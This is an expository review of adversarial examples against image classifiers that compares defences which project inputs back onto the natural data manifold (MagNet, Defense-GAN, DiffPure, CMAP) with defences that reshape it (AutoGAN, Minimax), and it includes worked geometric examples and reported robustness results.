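# Adversarial Defences That Preserve or Reshape the Data Manifold

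## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that names what a picture shows. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but returns some other animal for a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and later work has reduced it without removing it.

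Many proposed defences rest on a geometrical picture in which an image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Natural images seem to lie on or near a thin, low-dimensional region of that space, called the natural data manifold. A preserving defence takes this region as given and tries to return a suspicious input to it before classification. A reshaping defence changes either the set onto which a network maps its inputs or the training examples, so that the classes become easier to classify robustly. The two approaches reflect a disagreement about whether the data themselves make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

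### Budgets, scores and attacks

An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of a different animal, so attacks are restricted to a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm (a rule for measuring size). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three widely used norms. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is an $L_\infty$ change of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest value of a colour channel. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures what people notice. Stating the norm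 and budget does make the attacker's power explicit, and a robustness figure means very little without them.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. A more robust network from 2023, in the same study, has 71.07% robust accuracy.

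An input is robust only if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs whose labels stay the same under all of them. This gives an upper bound on the true robustness, since a better attack can only lower the count. The bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image.

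The simplest attack reverses the logic of training. Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $J(\theta, \mathbf{x}, c)$, a number that is large when the network's output for the image $\mathbf{x}$ is far from the correct class $c$. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

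$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbf{x} + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\theta, \mathbf{x}, c)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. For a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, this step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$, so a change too small to see can have a large effect.

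Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size, pulls the result back inside the budget after each step, and usually runs from several random starting points. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that stays high until the classifier gives the wrong label.

The most direct response is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the goal as a problem with two layers:

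$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},c)} \Big[ \max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}, c) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving clean images and FGSM examples equal weight. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size as a control, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, so training on small changes in general did not explain the improvement. Examples made against one of their networks also often fooled the other. This tendency of adversarial examples made for one classifier to fool others is called transferability, and it is important in the debate over what causes adversarial examples.

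An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including any network placed before the classifier. Such a network does not stop the attack by itself, because the attacker can usually compute gradients through it and the classifier together. *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Lindqvist and Izmailov, 2020) notes that a small customisation of the Carlini-Wagner attack overcame MagNet, a defence that moves inputs towards the natural data manifold before classifying them. If a defence has been tested only against attacks on the bare classifier, its score is therefore suspect.

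### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is that real high-dimensional data tend to lie on a manifold of relatively low dimension (*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, 2026). *AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018) illustrates this with a letter S drawn on a sheet of paper. The S has only one dimension, even though the paper has two, because it could be pulled into a straight line.

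For images the gap is far larger. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions in that space account for 90% of the variation across the dataset, and 216 directions for 95%. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of one class at a time, and got about 10 with one estimator and about 20 with another. The second estimator underestimates the dimension when samples are scarce, so 20 is better read as a lower bound. The evidence supports saying that photographs lie on or near a smooth surface, but not that they lie exactly on one.

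A change to an image is on-manifold if it produces another plausible natural image, as when a letter tilts or a pen stroke gets thicker. It is off-manifold if the result lies outside the manifold, as when speckles appear on a background that is uniformly black in every real example.

Ordinary adversarial perturbations are mostly off-manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on synthetic data whose manifold they knew exactly. The data consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a classifier in the usual way and then looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result is encouraging for defences that try to undo an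 attack by projecting the input back onto the manifold. However, they fixed the letter and font at their true values during the search, and a real defender does not know the letter.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, measured the angles using synthetic circles in spaces with between 1 and 500 off-manifold dimensions. Between 88% and 97% of FGSM perturbations lay within 10° of the perpendicular. Extra off-manifold dimensions also give an attacker more perpendicular directions to use. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, where attacked images shift towards directions that clean images rarely occupy. That evidence concerns the model's internal representations, so it bears less directly on pixel space.

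Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found some by searching only among images that a generative model could produce. In one, the change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were significantly harder to find and usually needed a larger change in the pixels. They count as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, since a classifier is right to label a 5 as a 6 once it has been changed into one. Returning inputs to the manifold does not help against these examples, because they are already on it.

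### An example in the plane

An example with two training points illustrates these ideas. Let each input have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Class A has one training example, at $(-1, 0)$, and class B has one, at $(1, 0)$. The natural data lie on the line $y = 0$, so any movement in $y$ is off-manifold.

The classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x + 10y)$ assigns an input to B when $x + 10y$ is positive and to A when it is negative. It classifies clean data perfectly. Because $y$ is zero at every training point, the data don't constrain the weight on $y$, and the classifier would be just as accurate on clean data if the 10 were replaced with 3 or −200.

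Moving A to $(-1, 0.11)$ changes its score to $-1 + 1.1 = 0.1$ and flips its label to B. The distance from a point to a linear boundary is its absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector. From A's original position, this is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, although the nearest genuine example of B is 2 away. An FGSM step raises both coordinates by $\epsilon$ and flips the label once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/11. The shortest route from A to the boundary is within 6° of the perpendicular to the data line, much as in the experiments on letters and circles.

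Melamed and colleagues show that training can be expected to produce a similar classifier when a two-layer network learns from data that lie in a flat subspace. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding input, so a weight on a coordinate that is always zero stays at its random starting value. A leftover weight of 10 would be unlikely in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions the effects of many modest leftover weights add up. Melamed and colleagues prove that, given enough off-manifold dimensions, a small change perpendicular to the subspace will very probably flip the label.

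The variation in $y$ does not have to be exactly zero either. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) worked out the linear case for normally distributed data whose variance in one direction was a millionth of that in the other. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the classification of only 0.2% of the points. The tilt barely changes clean accuracy but sharply reduces the distance from the data to the boundary.

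A preserving defence sets $y$ back to 0 before classifying, so the attacked point $(-1, 0.11)$ returns to $(-1, 0)$ and gets its proper label. The bad weight of 10 remains but now multiplies zero, so the attacker has to push $x$ itself more than 1 unit, past the midpoint between the classes. This is the best possible result, but it depends on the defender knowing the manifold perfectly. For photographs, the defender has to approximate the manifold with a generative model, and passing an input through such a model to remove an attack is called purification. If the approximation returned A at $y = 0.11$ instead of 0, the classifier would multiply the error by 10 and still give the wrong label.

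A reshaping defence can leave the incoming point unchanged and spread out the training points, with examples of A at $(-1, y)$ and of B at $(1, y)$ for every $y$ from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose the classifier is $\operatorname{sign}(x + wy)$. Labelling $(-1, 0.5)$ correctly requires $-1 + 0.5w < 0$, so $w$ must be below 2. Labelling $(-1, -0.5)$ correctly requires $w$ to be above −2. The distance from A to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{1 + w^2}$, which is now more than $1/\sqrt{5}$, or roughly 0.45, compared with 0.10 before. This is less than the distance of 1 that perfect projection gives, but the defence needs no projection at test time. It relies instead on the defender's judgement that $(-1, 0.5)$ belongs to A.

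A third option changes neither the inputs nor the data. Melamed and colleagues found that starting from smaller weights, or adding a penalty on large ones ($L_2$ regularisation), made their networks more robust to perpendicular changes. In the plane example, a penalty on the weight for $y$ would push it towards zero without changing the two original training points. The example therefore shows that data can leave a model free to learn a weight that makes it vulnerable, but not that changing the data is the only way to prevent this.

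### Two senses of "reshape"

Spreading the training points changes the data the classifier learns from, as does work on robust datasets, which are training sets altered so that ordinary training gives a robust classifier. Other defences change the set onto which inputs are mapped at test time. We can show this in the same two-dimensional example by keeping the original classifier, with its weight of 10 on $y$, and multiplying $x$ by 5 before classification. This maps clean examples of A to $(-5, 0)$ and those of B to $(5, 0)$, where no natural data lie. The combined score is $5x + 10y$, and the boundary is again $1/\sqrt{5}$ from A. The defences that Lindqvist and co-authors published in 2018 and 2020 train a network to do the mapping, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other.

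Neither kind of reshaping alters the natural images an attacker starts from. A photograph of a panda has the same pixels whatever the defender does, just as A stays at $(-1, 0)$ in both versions of the example, and the attacker's budget is measured from that starting point. A reshaping defence can move only the boundary of the whole system around those fixed points. An adaptive attacker will treat the map and the classifier in the example as the single function $5x + 10y$, so robustness depends on the distance from A to that function's boundary.

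Lindqvist and Izmailov explicitly contrasted the two families in 2020. They classed MagNet, Defense-GAN, PixelDefend and APE-GAN as defences that move inputs towards the original manifold, and argued from transferability that this was a mistake. If the same adversarial examples fool neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, they reasoned, the common factor is the dataset, and so "the manifold needs to be reshaped and not preserved". Lindqvist and colleagues had been less sure of the division in their 2018 paper, where they wrote that AutoGAN both preserved the manifold and "enhanced" it. The network reproduced clean digits but turned some attacked digits into images unlike any in MNIST.

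## The case for preserving: returning inputs to the natural data manifold

The defences that Lindqvist and Izmailov rejected rest on the argument that if attacks work by pushing inputs off the natural data manifold, moving an input back before classifying it should remove the attack.

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, added two practical arguments for this approach. First, the defender learns the manifold from natural examples alone, so the defence is not tied to any particular attack, whereas adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attacks used in training. Second, the defence does not change the classifier, so one projection network can protect many classifiers, including ones the defender cannot retrain.

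Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, describe a case in which each class lies on its own manifold, the manifolds do not touch, and the classifier labels every point on them correctly. Every misclassified point then lies off these manifolds, and moving it to the nearest point on one of them should restore the right label.

A short calculation gives the protection that an exact projection would provide. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a natural image, $\mathbf{x}'$ an attacked version at an $L_2$ distance of at most $\epsilon$, and $P(\mathbf{x}')$ the manifold point nearest to $\mathbf{x}'$. Because $\mathbf{x}$ is itself on the manifold, $P(\mathbf{x}')$ is at least as close to $\mathbf{x}'$ as $\mathbf{x}$ is. So

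$$\|P(\mathbf{x}') - \mathbf{x}\| \;\le\; \|P(\mathbf{x}') - \mathbf{x}'\| + \|\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}\| \;\le\; 2\epsilon$$

The attacker can only move the classifier's input to manifold points within $2\epsilon$ of the original. If the classes lie further apart than that, and the classifier is right everywhere on the manifold, every attack within the budget fails. This guarantee assumes an exact projection $P$, but every defence in the family has to approximate $P$ with a trained network, and attackers have mostly targeted that approximation.

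### MagNet and APE-GAN

Meng and Chen built MagNet from autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output by way of a simpler internal representation. It copies well only what resembles its training data, so the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{x} - ae(\mathbf{x})\|$ serves as a rough measure of distance from the manifold. MagNet handles an input in two stages:

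1. A detector rejects the input if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of natural validation images. On CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's output for $\mathbf{x}$ with its output for $ae(\mathbf{x})$, since copying should hardly change the label probabilities of a natural image.
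2. If the input passes every detector, a "reformer" replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $ae(\mathbf{x})$, and the classifier labels the result.

MagNet's detectors easily catch large changes to an image, and its reformer easily corrects small ones. On CIFAR-10, its performance dipped for intermediate changes, which were too large for the reformer and too small for the detectors, but it still detected or corrected more than 80% of those attacked images.

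These tests assumed an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet. The $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the undefended classifiers to 0% accuracy on both datasets. MagNet raised this to 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, with rejected adversarial examples counted as successes. It lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

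When the attacker also knew the autoencoder, the attack beat the reformer every time. Meng and Chen had expected this, because MagNet and the classifier together are another imperfect classifier. They proposed keeping the choice of autoencoder secret. The defender trains eight autoencoders, with a penalty for similarity between them, and picks one at random for each use. An attack made for one autoencoder left accuracy at about 0% if the defender had picked the same one, and above 90% otherwise. Average accuracy with random choice was about 81%, which is roughly what one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight, so the protection came from the attacker's wrong guesses rather than from the projection.

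Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated MagNet without access to its autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single small change to each image that would get past all of them, both as detectors and as reformers. These changes also got past MagNet's autoencoders, on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet did force somewhat larger changes, with the average $L_2$ distance rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet also fails against attacks that measure the change by the sum of the absolute pixel differences.

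APE-GAN replaces the autoencoder with the generator of a GAN. A generator normally turns random noise into an image, but this one takes in an attacked image and learns to output a clean one. It trains on FGSM examples, so it loses some of the independence from particular attacks that Meng and Chen valued. Carlini and Wagner ran their existing attack through the generator and the classifier together and succeeded on every image. The distance needed to fool the classifier rose only slightly on MNIST, from 2.04 to 2.17, and rose from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

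They also looked at why APE-GAN failed. The adversarial examples lay 4.3 from the originals on average, and the generator increased that distance to 5.8 in the "recovered" images. The increase alone does not prove that the generator projected badly, since even an exact projection can land up to twice as far from the original as the adversarial example was. The images themselves are stronger evidence, because faint lines from the attack became more pronounced after recovery, whereas an exact projection would have returned a natural image.

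### Searching a generator's outputs

A network that processes an image in one pass can be driven to output almost anything. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, avoided this by searching among images that an ordinary GAN can produce. The generator $G$ learns from natural images to turn a short list of random numbers $\mathbf{z}$, called a latent vector, into a picture. At test time the defence works as follows:

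1. Draw several latent vectors at random as starting points.
2. From each one, use gradient descent to reduce the distance between $G(\mathbf{z})$ and the input $\mathbf{x}$.
3. Keep the latent vector that comes closest, $\mathbf{z}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}} \|G(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2$.
4. Discard $\mathbf{x}$ and classify $G(\mathbf{z}^*)$.

The classifier receives the generator's reconstruction instead of the attacker's pixels. A speckled background can survive reconstruction only if some latent vector produces speckles, and a generator trained on clean digits should have no such vector. Samangouei and colleagues reported that the defence gave consistent protection on two image datasets without assuming any particular attack. They also acknowledged that a poorly trained GAN would harm performance on both clean and attacked images, and that it is hard to choose how many descent steps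 and starting points to use without knowing the attack.

PixelDefend applies the same idea with probabilities. It uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from those before it and so assigns a probability to the whole image. PixelDefend reports that adversarial images mostly have low probability under this model, and it uses the model to turn them into more probable images.

Both methods put a long or awkward computation in front of the classifier, which makes gradients hard to obtain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that this often only makes a defence look secure. Their technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Jang and colleagues cite that work and *The Robust Manifold Defense* as evidence that Defense-GAN and related methods are still vulnerable,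 despite the appeal of the theory.

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, give two reasons for the failures. These defences rely on the generator to remove the attack completely, but generators overestimate some parts of the data distribution and underestimate others. The classifier behind the generator also remains as fragile as before, which was the problem in the plane example, where the projection returned A at $y = 0.11$. Nandy and colleagues considered a defence by Schott and colleagues, which models each class separately and works on MNIST, the only effective exception at the time.

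Nandy and colleagues' own response, RBF-CNN, models small patches instead of whole images. It learns a dictionary of 3×3-pixel patches, 232 of them for CIFAR-10, and rebuilds each part of the input as a weighted mixture of them. They train the classifier on the rebuilt images, so the method no longer leaves the classifier unchanged. They report robustness under the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. They also describe the rebuilt images as forming a "more compact manifold" than the originals, which moves the method some way towards reshaping.

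### Classes on separate pieces

Jang and colleagues proved that many generators produce a set of images with the wrong overall shape, however well they are trained. The latent vectors usually come from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers a connected region, and a continuous function always maps a connected region to a connected set. If natural images of cats and trucks lie on separate pieces of the manifold, a generator that produces both must also produce images in between that are neither.

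The formal result concerns regions where a distribution's density is at least some threshold $\lambda^*$. Suppose the latent distribution is a mixture of $n_Z$ Gaussians, the data lie on $n_X$ separate pieces, and the gaps between classes are wide compared with the noise in the data. If $n_Z < n_X$ and the generator is continuous, then for a suitable threshold the generator's high-density region has a different number of pieces from that of the real data. The generator therefore assigns appreciable density to some points that the real distribution almost never produces. A search like Defense-GAN's can return one of these points.

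In the plane example, the classifier is $\operatorname{sign}(x + 10y)$, and a continuous generator that produces both A at $(-1, 0)$ and B at $(1, 0)$ must also produce a path between them. If the path runs straight along $y = 0$, projection returns the attacked point $(-1, 0.11)$ to A. If the path instead rises from A to $(-1, 0.5)$, crosses to $(1, 0.5)$ and comes down to B, the attacked point is already on it, so projection leaves the point unchanged and the classifier still mislabels it as B.

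Jang and colleagues tested this on three two-dimensional toy datasets: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals and two concentric circles. They moved points 0.2 perpendicular to the true curves, then measured how far the projected points landed from their original positions. With too few Gaussians, the average error was 0.65 for the moons, 1.52 for the spirals and 0.70 for the circles, so the defence left points further from their original positions than the attack had. Sometimes the search began on the wrong curve and stayed there, which more starting points can fix. In other cases it moved onto a bridge between curves.

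Using one Gaussian per class, each trained only on that class, greatly reduced the errors, to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. But the number of classes is only a guess at the number of pieces, since photographs of one class may well fall into several groups that nobody has counted.

### Attacks along the manifold

Even an exact projection with the right number of pieces does not stop on-manifold attacks, such as the altered digits of Stutz and colleagues, because it leaves them unchanged. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) similarly argues that adversarial examples from a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

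The argument for preserving the manifold sets aside errors on the manifold itself. Jang and colleagues assume a classifier that makes no such errors. Meng and Chen define an adversarial example as one that does not occur naturally, so on-manifold mistakes count as ordinary test errors. That definition is defensible, but an attacker can exploit either kind of error.

Projection can even help an attacker change an image by more than the budget $\epsilon$ allows. If the manifold doubles back on itself, a correctly classified image and a misclassified one could lie $1.9\epsilon$ apart on opposite arms, too far for the attacker to move directly. But a move of $0.96\epsilon$ across the gap ends up closer to the far arm, and projection then moves the image the rest of the way. In practice, the gain from removing off-manifold attacks may be far larger than this loss, since on-manifold examples are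 harder to find. Still, after a perfect projection, robustness depends on how well the classifier does on the manifold.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, gave the preserving approach a much better approximation of natural images than earlier GANs had. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard example. It first adds random noise to the input. In one common version the noisy image at time $t$ is

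$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}' + t\,\mathbf{n}, \qquad \mathbf{n} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{I})$$

The model then runs the process backwards from time $t$ to 0. At each step it moves the image in the direction $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log p_t(\mathbf{x})$, along which the density of noisy natural images rises fastest, and usually adds a little fresh noise. The noise added before this reversal is meant to mask the attacker's small, precise pattern while leaving the large shapes visible, and the model then fills in plausible detail as it removes the noise.

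The noise level $t$ must be chosen carefully, because too little noise leaves the attack intact and too much erases the object. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, point out that different attacks call for different amounts. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, they run DiffPure with $t = 0.1$ against $L_\infty$ attacks and $t = 0.075$ against $L_2$ attacks, which weakens the claim that the defender need not know the type of attack in advance.

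Zhang and colleagues used Defense-GAN's search with a stronger generator. They first compared the statistics of clean, generated and attacked images. Generated images were about as close to clean ones as clean images were to each other, while attacked images were much further away. This supports the idea that a good generator can produce natural images without reproducing attacks. Their method, CMAP, uses a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns a latent vector into an image in a single step and always gives the same image for the same vector. CMAP draws ten latent vectors and adjusts them over 200 steps on CIFAR-10. The loss measures how much the generated images differ from the input in pixel values and local structure, with a penalty when the latent vectors' mean and spread drift from those of the original Gaussian. The classifier then labels all ten generated images,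 and the final label is decided by vote.

The penalty was necessary because without it, the generated image began to reproduce the attacker's noise if the search ran too long. A generator flexible enough to match any photograph closely can apparently match some off-manifold detail too, so the defender has to keep it from fitting the input too well. Too little flexibility is also harmful. Clean accuracy fell to 45.80% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the consistency model with a GAN.

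The main results for CIFAR-10 under the $L_\infty$ norm are below. PGD+EOT is a projected gradient descent attack that averages its gradients over several runs of a randomised defence. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. All figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Defence | Clean | PGD+EOT, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD+EOT, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
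| DiffPure | 90.27 | 48.27 | 64.93 | 13.33 | 21.40 |
| CMAP | 88.73 | 74.60 | 78.67 | 64.53 | 80.73 |

CMAP's lead is impressive, but the last column gives reason for caution. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise when the budget doubles. The two-point rise is within the variation between runs, but it is odd that accuracy did not fall. AutoAttack probably could not target CMAP effectively, because Zhang and colleagues took the gradients from a simulated diffusion process, following Lee and Kim's 2023 re-evaluation of diffusion purification, rather than from CMAP's own search.

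CMAP's designers also built an attack specifically for it. The attack searches the latent space for images that the classifier gets wrong, then pulls them back inside the perturbation budget, so it is close to an on-manifold attack. It reduced CMAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68% at 8/255, lower than under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, accuracy under the attack was 47% at 4/255, but ordinary PGD+EOT had already reduced it to 39.87%. The CIFAR-10 figure would still be well above DiffPure's, but it comes from a single attack by the defence's own designers, who leave stronger attacks to future work.

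### Training the classifier as well

If the classifier behind the projection is still fragile, an obvious step is to train it too. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, put an autoencoder $M$ inside adversarial training. They train $M$ on clean images and then freeze it. Each training attack looks for the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that does most harm after the autoencoder has processed the image, and the classifier learns from the result:

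$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},c)} \Big[ \max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \epsilon} J\big(\theta, M(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}), c\big) \Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, adding the autoencoder raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 48.45% to 82.20%, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.75% to 82.34%. AutoAttack thus lowered the defended classifier's accuracy by only 0.14 points. Single-step FGSM lowered it further, to 79.21%, although AutoAttack is normally far stronger. Li and colleagues give the likely reason, which is that the defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the autoencoder. They say that attacking the autoencoder and classifier together would greatly weaken the defence.

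In another experiment, they made PGD adversarial examples on a separate network, a ResNet-34, and tested them on the classifier with and without the autoencoder. Accuracy was 61.13% with it and 61.27% without it, so the autoencoder made no difference against this attack. The result also means that the defended classifier's true robust accuracy is at most 61.13%, not 82.20%.

Its small size may help explain this. The CIFAR-10 version has three layers of three small filters each, or about 250 parameters. Each output pixel depends on only a 7 by 7 patch of input pixels, so the network can smooth local patterns but cannot check whether the whole image is plausible. Calling it a projection onto the manifold of photographs therefore overstates what it does. Li and colleagues propose keeping spare autoencoders and choosing among them at random, which is essentially MagNet's strategy and is vulnerable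 to the same attack, in which the attacker trains copies of the autoencoders.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, drop the projection at test time and use the manifold only to choose training examples. They work with long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. Standard adversarial training does badly on the rare classes, and they argue that this is partly because its attacks drift into regions where no real example of the class would lie. Their method, MCAT, trains a small generator $G_c$ for each class $c$. The generator produces features (the classifier's internal description of an image, $\phi(\mathbf{x})$) instead of pixels, which is easier when a class has few examples. The training attack then maximises

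$$J(\theta, \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}, c) - \lambda \min_{\mathbf{z}} \big\|\phi(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - G_c(\mathbf{z})\big\|_2^2$$

The second term penalises an attack more the further its features move from those of its class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A separate part of the method spreads the classes at equal angles in feature space, so that common classes do not take up the space of rare ones. The method puts nothing in front of the classifier at test time, so there is no module to keep secret, and standard attacks can target the whole defence.

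Xian and colleagues tested MCAT on a version of CIFAR-100 with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. MCAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.60%, compared with 24.60% for standard adversarial training and 31.50% for the best earlier method. On the rare classes it was 20.00%, compared with 11.20% and 16.10% respectively. Clean accuracy rose from 55.30% with standard adversarial training to 62.30% with MCAT.

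The manifold penalty accounts for only part of this. Added alone to their baseline, it raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.90% to 27.60%, and accuracy on rare classes from 12.10% to 15.80%. Equal spacing alone gave 28.60% and 14.90%. Most of the overall gain appeared only when they used both.

It is also unclear how much of a manifold the generators learn. As Xian and colleagues write the training loss, each $G_c(\mathbf{z})$ should match the features of an image drawn independently of $\mathbf{z}$. A generator would minimise this loss by ignoring $\mathbf{z}$ and always outputting the average feature of the class. The penalty would then measure distance from that average, which could well help rare classes but doesn't require a manifold. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that regions far from the manifold have negligible probability. This may be true of natural images,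 but it doesn't restrict which inputs an attacker can choose.

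## The case for reshaping: mapping inputs onto an altered manifold

Even a perfect projection onto the natural data manifold does not separate two classes that lie close together on it. A reshaping defence can map inputs to images that no camera would produce, as long as the classes are easier to tell apart there. It may also have less to model, since a generator that only has to keep a truck recognisable doesn't need to reproduce its windows in detail. Lindqvist and colleagues built AutoGAN on this idea in 2018, and Lindqvist and Izmailov followed it with Minimax in 2020. Their main reason for reshaping was the more ambitious claim that the natural manifold is itself the source of adversarial examples.

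### From transferability to reshaping

In full, the argument from transferability that Lindqvist and Izmailov give runs as follows:

1. Adversarial examples made for one classifier also fool classifiers of very different kinds.
2. The only thing these classifiers have in common is the dataset, which determines the data manifold and the probability distribution.
3. So the dataset causes adversarial examples, and its low-probability regions are the specific fault.
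4. A defence that returns inputs to the original manifold leaves this fault in place.
5. So a defence should reshape the manifold.

The claim that these classifiers share only the dataset is too strong. They also share a task and, by Lindqvist's own explanation of the fault, a tendency to put the boundary about midway between the classes. If adversarial examples arise only when uneven data is combined with that tendency, changing how classifiers learn might work as well as changing the data. In the plane example, a penalty on large weights would work.

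Attributing adversarial examples to low-probability regions does not by itself favour reshaping. PixelDefend, one of the works that Lindqvist and Izmailov cite for this explanation, is a preserving defence. The case for reshaping also requires that the decision boundary be in the wrong place even for inputs that a preserving defence has returned to the manifold.

### How a gap moves the boundary

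Lindqvist and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Training samples cover the manifold unevenly, which leaves pockets with no examples of one class. Classifiers tend to place the boundary at the same distance from the points of each class, so it shifts into the pocket.

In an invented example, a line through image space runs from threes to sevens, with the true boundary at 0. If the nearest training three is at −1 and the nearest training seven is at 1, the classifier puts its boundary at the midpoint, 0, and is right everywhere on the line. If removing some training sevens leaves the nearest one at 2, the classifier's boundary moves to 0.5, and it labels every seven between 0 and 0.5 as a three. A seven at 0.6 is still labelled correctly, but a change of just over 0.1 is enough to flip its label, although the true boundary is 0.6 away.

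On this view, the changes can be imperceptible because the misplaced boundary runs close to genuine sevens. They transfer between classifiers because any classifier trained to put its boundary at the midpoint misplaces it in the same way. Adversarial training helps because it fills the pocket with correctly labelled examples, which moves the boundary back.

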